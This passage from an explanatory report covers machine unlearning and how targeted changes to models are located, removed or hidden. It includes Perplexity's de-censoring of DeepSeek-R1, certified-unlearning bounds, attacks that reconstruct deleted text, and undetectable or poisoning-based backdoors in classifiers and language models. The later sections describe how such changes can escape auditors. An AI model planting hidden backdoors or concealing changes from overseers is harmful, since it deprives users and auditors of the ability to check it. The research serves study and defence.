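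The argument that finding a protection helps to remove it is also weakest in the situation where TRACER works, because an attacker who can compare the edited model with the original can already use the original to generate the erased pictures. A map would help more with removal if the attacker had only the edited model, but TRACER can't produce one without the original.

To measure directly how much finding a protection helps to remove it, an experiment would have to give two groups the same protected model and budget, and tell only one group what the developer had protected. None of the location or removal studies described here did this.

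### A public case: R1 1776

In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity openly located and removed a targeted change in another company's model, DeepSeek-R1. The change was political censorship, not a safety measure. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, avoided subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive or repeated the official position on them. Perplexity released a retrained version, R1 1776, on 18 February, according to the announcement quoted in TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*.

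Perplexity found the topics by asking human experts, not through output statistics. The experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party was known to censor, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. Perplexity used the list to build a classifier that recognised related questions in several languages. It collected 40,000 prompts with the classifier, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, and retrained the model on selected questions and answers.

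On its *R1 1776* model page, Perplexity says it then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples covering sensitive subjects, with human annotators and other language models as judges. It also reports that R1 1776 did as well as the original model on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity was testing its own product, but anyone can download the weights and check the results.

Perplexity used the list to decide what to train on, and could also use it to check whether the retraining had worked. Without some idea of what a model avoids, a developer could retrain it and never notice that it still avoided some subjects.

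Perplexity had an unusually easy task, though, because Chinese censorship is well documented and users can see when a model evades a question about a censored topic. If a company had quietly removed one person's records, experts would have no such public evidence to work from. The reasoning tests compare R1 1776 with the original R1, so they don't show how much work the list saved. Measuring that would require a version retrained without the list.

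## What it costs to hide a protection

To hide a protection, a developer has to make the modified model hard to tell apart from a model that would not arouse suspicion. This can reduce accuracy, increase computing time, remove useful information from the model's answers, or weaken the protection itself. The size of these effects depends on which model the developer imitates and what the attacker can see.

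### A definition of being hard to tell apart

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so the same data and method can produce many slightly different models. The definition of certified unlearning that Ashiq and colleagues use compares the models that an unlearning method might produce with those that retraining without the protected data might produce. For every set T of possible models,

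P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The developer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values mean better concealment. If both are 0, the two kinds of model are equally likely to turn out any given way.

T can be the set of models that any given test flags. If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of retrained models, then with ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, it can catch at most 1.65 per cent of unlearned models. This limit applies even to an observer who has the weights and unlimited computing power, but not to one who also has the version from before the change.

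Developers can get such a guarantee by adding random noise to the weights. Ashiq and colleagues move the weights towards their target in one calculated step, then add noise with a standard deviation of

σ = (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where Δ is an upper limit on how far the step could have missed. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each weight is almost ten times Δ, and halving ε doubles it. They tested this version on logistic regression, a simple classifier with one layer of weights, and accuracy fell only slightly. The exact calculation is too expensive for large networks, so they also derived an approximate version.

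### Which model to resemble

The same formula works with other reference models. Ashiq and colleagues replace the retrained model with one that gives near-uniform outputs on the protected images and accurate outputs on everything else. A developer can certify that a model is hard to distinguish from that reference, even though anyone who tries a protected image will notice that the model is uncertain about it.

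They state that no model can meet both standards for overlapping protected sets. The earlier ten-class example shows why. A uniform output has an entropy of 2.30 nats, while a model that has never seen the picture gives about 1.55. Suppose a test flags any model whose entropy on that picture is above 2. In an invented case, it flags 98 per cent of models trained towards uniform outputs and 2 per cent of retrained ones. If one method met both standards, applying the formula twice would give, with a negligible δ,

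0.98 ≤ e^(2ε) × 0.02

This requires an ε of at least 1.9, but the definitions limit ε to below 1, which keeps the right-hand side under 0.15. Better training can't fix this, because the two goals require different outputs for the same picture.

There would be no conflict for a picture that a retrained model was already completely unsure about. But in practice the conflict can be worse than in the example. On the house-number photographs described earlier, the retrained model was almost as confident about the protected images as the original model was.

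Using one method for some pictures and the other for the rest doesn't satisfy both definitions either, if we read them literally. A model retrained without the second group has trained on the first group in the ordinary way, so it gives confident outputs for pictures that should get uniform ones. The developer would need a new reference model, retrained without the second group and trained to give uniform outputs for the first.

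A second conflict arises when the attacker has kept the original model. In the earlier hospital example, retraining without a record lowers the record's score by the amount that training on it had added. To hide that drop, the hospital would have to keep the score at its old level, but then the record would still look like training data to someone with only the new model. The hospital can avoid both problems only if the original model memorised little about the record.

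### Imitating a model that never saw the data

*LoTUS* was one attempt to imitate a model that never saw the protected data. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, which doesn't match entropy directly. Ordinary label smoothing trains a classifier on labels that give each wrong class a small probability. With ten classes and a smoothing rate of 0.2, the target is 0.82 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of the others. The method combines gradient ascent with a negative smoothing rate, which lowers the probability of the correct answer and raises the probabilities of the wrong ones evenly.

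The method was tuned twice, once for the strongest forgetting and once for the closest match to a retrained model. The table shows results for removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images. The fourth column shows how often an attack correctly told protected images from unseen ones, where about 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

| Model | Wrong on protected images | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Minutes |
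|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 8.1% | 91.6% | 50.7% | 24.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 94.6% | 55.0% | 0.3 |
| Random relabelling | 2.8% | 94.1% | 52.2% | 2.0 |
| Smoothing, strongest forgetting | 25.1% | 84.8% | 56.4% | 3.1 |
| Smoothing, closest to retrained | 6.0% | 93.6% | 52.3% | 3.1 |

Forgetting the protected images more thoroughly made them easier to identify. The model that did this got a quarter of them wrong, about three times as many as the retrained model. Gradient ascent left the images almost as easy to identify, probably because the model still got nearly all of them right, as it would with training data.

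The version tuned to resemble retraining hid the images better than the strong version and was more accurate on the test images. So concealment didn't reduce accuracy here, but it required a retrained model to compare with, and people usually use these methods to avoid retraining. Retraining took 25 minutes in this test. When Di and colleagues removed one class from ImageNet, retraining took 26 hours, while the faster version of their method took under a minute. Developers of large language models usually have no retrained model to compare with.

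The simpler random relabelling hid the images equally well in this test, although it had overshot badly when researchers used it to remove whole classes. The gaps between methods are small, and Hayes and colleagues showed that a common attack can miss differences that an item-by-item attack would find.

Di and colleagues also prove a privacy guarantee, but it conceals something else. It limits how much the prediction for a protected item can depend on the item's true label:

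P(prediction | true label y) / P(prediction | true label y′) ≤ e^ε

A perfect score means that the label makes no difference. The retrained model would score badly, since it classified 92 per cent of the protected images correctly. Pursuing this guarantee therefore makes a model less like a retrained one, much as training towards uniform outputs does.

### Giving customers less information

A company that hosts its model can restrict what customers see without changing the weights. Chen and colleagues, who first showed that deleting a record can expose it, tested several such restrictions and one change to the training. The table shows the AUC of their before-and-after attack on a logistic regression model of New York check-ins. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and each range covers four versions of the attack.

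| Defence | Attack AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97–0.98 |
| Show the top three probabilities | 0.96–0.97 |
| Show only the top probability | 0.95 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.61–0.65 |
| Show only the top label | 0.45–0.55 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4.64 | 0.51–0.52 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.7 | 0.48–0.50 |

Hiding all but the top probability did almost nothing to stop the attack. The attacker can divide the remaining probability evenly among the other classes and continue as before, because the top value alone shows most of the change.

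Showing only the label worked because removing one record rarely changes the model's top answer. But customers lose the confidence score, so a doctor using a skin-disease classifier couldn't tell a melanoma diagnosis with 0.51 confidence from one with 0.99. Chen and colleagues also warn that other researchers have recovered much of the hidden probabilities from labels alone. Chen's team did not test its attack with that method added.

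Temperature scaling, the softening step in *LoTUS*, seems to cost less, because customers still get probabilities along with the same top answer. But the result may depend on an attacker who doesn't adapt, because the scaling is reversible:

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / T

Anyone who has precise probabilities and knows the temperature T can recover the original difference between two answers' logits by multiplying the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities by T. In the example with four diagnoses, a temperature of 2 lowers this logarithm for the top two answers from 2 to 1, and doubling it restores the original value.

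None of these restrictions on outputs protects an open-weight model.

### Learning less from each record

Differential privacy applies during training. It uses the same formula as certified unlearning, but compares models trained on two data sets that differ by one record. If ε is small, the original model learned little from any one person's record, so removing the record later changes little. This avoids the second conflict above, because there is hardly any training bonus to hide.

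In the tests by Chen and colleagues, differential privacy made the attack no better than guessing at both values of ε, but the two values give very different guarantees. With ε = 0.7, an attack with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can catch at most about 2 per cent of deleted records. With ε = 4.64, the factor e^ε is about 104, so the guarantee would allow an attack with the same false-alarm rate to catch all of them. The result at ε = 4.64 shows only that this attack failed, and a better one might succeed.

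Differential privacy lowers a model's accuracy because it adds noise at every training step. Chen and colleagues call this loss inevitable but don't report its size. Without that figure, it is hard to judge their finding that differential privacy reduces the attack to guessing, because a model that had learned nothing would do the same.

The developer has to train the original model with differential privacy, so the method can't hide the deletion of a record that a model has already memorised. It is also poorly suited to removing a whole topic, such as knowledge about viruses, which may come from thousands of documents. ε grows in proportion to the number of records, so ten records at ε = 0.7 give an ε of 7, and the factor rises from 2 to more than 1,000.

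### Training against a known attack

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning*, built the attack by Chen and colleagues into the unlearning process. Their method alternates between two steps. The first keeps the model's answers accurate while moving it towards a substitute for a fully retrained model, which takes less compute to produce because it is trained on only a fifth of the retain set. The second changes the weights so that the attack no longer reveals whether the protected records were in the original training data.

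They measure the attacker's advantage as

advantage = |attack's estimated probability of membership − 0.5|

On census records, the attack's advantage was about 0.5 after full retraining, the highest possible value, and below 0.1 with the method. On three image collections, the advantage with the method was about 0.2, so the attack's guesses still clearly favoured one answer. With 1 per cent of the data removed, accuracy on house-number photographs was 87.8 per cent with the method, 89.8 per cent for the retrained model and 90.2 per cent for the original. On the census records, the method was slightly more accurate than retraining.

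The advantage counts only the deleted records. An attack that labelled every record "deleted" would also score 0.5 without telling deleted records from others, so the score for retraining doesn't show how well the attack worked. Liu and colleagues also trained their model to defeat the kind of attack they then tested it on. Their proof of privacy assumes that the attack's average estimate is 0.5, so it doesn't limit what a different attack could reveal.

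### Noise and later training

When an attacker has both sets of weights, the developer has to disguise the difference between them. The paper on *TRACE*, the attack that reconstructs deleted text from two versions of a language model, tests several ways to do this. In the table, overlap again measures how much of a deleted text the attack recovered. Perplexity is the modified model's perplexity on the deleted texts, and a lower value means weaker unlearning. The first five rows are for TinyLlama after gradient ascent, and the rest are for LLaMA2-7B after NPO.

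| Change | Overlap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (TinyLlama) | 0.88 | 20.2 |
| Noise during unlearning, moderate | 0.46 | 17.1 |
| Noise during unlearning, strongest | 0.41 | 16.3 |
| Dropping the smallest 80% of each update | 0.88 | 25.7 |
| Dropping the smallest 99% of each update | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| None (LLaMA2-7B) | 0.96 | 16.1 |
| Removing 30% of the finished model's weights | 0.85 | 13.6 |
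| Removing 50% of the finished model's weights | 0.64 | 5.1 |

Noise gave the best trade-off. It changed the stored vectors of the whole vocabulary, so the attacker could no longer see which words the deleted texts had contained. With moderate noise, only 6 per cent of the attacker's candidate tokens were right. But with the strongest noise, each token of the deleted texts was on average about 24 per cent more probable than after unlearning without noise, and the attack still recovered two fifths of the words in order. The reported trade-off covers only the deleted texts, and the noise may also have made the model worse at other things.

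Dropping small updates was much worse. At the 99 per cent setting, the deleted texts were so predictable to the model that it can't have unlearned much. Yet the attack worked almost as well as before, because the largest changes were enough to identify the right tokens.

The last two rows cover compression, which *TRACE* treats as a change a model may undergo after release. Here, too, the deleted text became harder to reconstruct as the model got better at predicting it.

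A developer can also train the model further on retained texts before publishing it. This weakened the attack by adding changes unrelated to the deleted material, and using more texts weakened it further, up to the 500 in the largest test. The extra training takes few resources, but a model described in the previous section regained most of its lost knowledge after training on retained texts. A developer would therefore have to check that the training hadn't removed the protection along with its trace.

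Full retraining protects better against reconstruction than any of these measures, but it is the most expensive option, and it doesn't hide a deletion from attackers who already have the deleted text and both versions of the model.

### Changes that nobody can detect

Cryptography can hide a change much more effectively. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest company can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can find. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the model's answer to specially altered inputs. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved with tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the requested amount.

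The first result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Without the key, an observer who can query both the original and the altered model can't feasibly find even one input on which they differ. This guarantee covers observers who see only outputs, but someone who could inspect the model's inner workings might notice the signature check.

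The second result also holds against observers who have the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of model, and the proof doesn't extend to modern language models. One kind passes its input through randomly chosen wave functions and trains a classifier on the results. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random features. The company follows the normal training procedure but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. Detecting the replacement would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

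Developers can't use these proofs to hide a safety measure. The proofs require the altered inputs to be so rare that ordinary data almost never contains one, and only the key holder can produce them. A protection against questions about dangerous viruses has to work when anyone asks such a question, so anyone can find an input on which the protected model differs from the original. The nearest equivalent would be a protection that covers only inputs nobody can guess, which would be of little use.

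A newer result, from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), limits how well developers could hide the boundary of a protection. It applies to hidden rules that enter a model only through labelled training examples. If a training procedure can teach the rule to a model from a set of examples, someone else can run the same procedure on a similar set and use the resulting model to predict which inputs the rule covers. Developers therefore can't use examples to install a rule that is too hard to learn from them. With the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, a defender can reconstruct the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it.

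Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. With the easier rule, the attacker's success at installing it and the defender's success at reconstructing it both rose with the number of examples they used. With the harder rule, neither did better than chance.

Refusal training also uses labelled examples of prompts that the model should refuse and prompts that it should answer. The same reasoning suggests that an outsider with enough examples of both could learn roughly where the boundary is. Defenders may struggle to find any backdoor triggers, but a model that openly refuses shows which side of the boundary each prompt is on. However, Kaneko studied backdoors, and the result covers reconstructing a rule, not detecting that one exists or removing it.

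### Secrecy and oversight

If attackers can't detect a change, auditors and users with the same access can't detect it either. The definition of certified unlearning applies equally to tests run by attackers and by regulators.

The case for secrecy is strongest when the existence of a protection is itself sensitive. A patient who asks a hospital to delete a record doesn't want the hospital to publish a list of patients whose records it deleted, or a model from which others can work out that list. For a hazardous subject, secrecy may also keep attackers from learning exactly what the developer blocked.

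That second benefit is probably small, since attackers often don't need to be told where the protections are. Secrecy also harms people who rely on the model's answers. A student who gets a wrong answer about ordinary virology can't tell that the developer removed the knowledge on purpose, so they have no reason to look elsewhere or complain. Researchers had a similar complaint about the hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

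The methods that hide a safety measure would hide censorship just as well. Perplexity would have found DeepSeek-R1 much harder to correct if the model had given plausible but slightly worse answers on the censored topics.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that testing a finished model can't rule out a backdoor, so anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted company has to accept the risk. They suggest checking the training instead. A company could prove mathematically that it ran an agreed procedure, with random numbers supplied by the party doing the checking. This requires considerably more computation than the training alone. Both sides must also agree on the procedure, but customers often rely on the company to design it.

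An auditor might use the same idea to check a safety change without finding its traces. The certified method of Ashiq and colleagues is a step in this direction, because it produces a certificate that lets a third party verify that the developer used the method. The public would then depend on the auditor to judge whether the list of protected inputs was reasonable.

Auditors who want to examine the change itself need the model from before and after it, but anyone else who obtains both versions may be able to reconstruct the deleted texts. *TRACE* therefore recommends strictly controlling access to stored versions and exposing as few of them as possible. A company could follow this advice and still be fairly open by publishing the general subjects it protects and showing the exact list and both versions only to auditors.

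That compromise isn't available when the original model is public. Anyone with enough skill can compare an edited open-weight model with its base, which is how the attack on image generators identifies erased concepts. If the publisher doesn't disclose the edit, ordinary users are the most likely to remain unaware of it.
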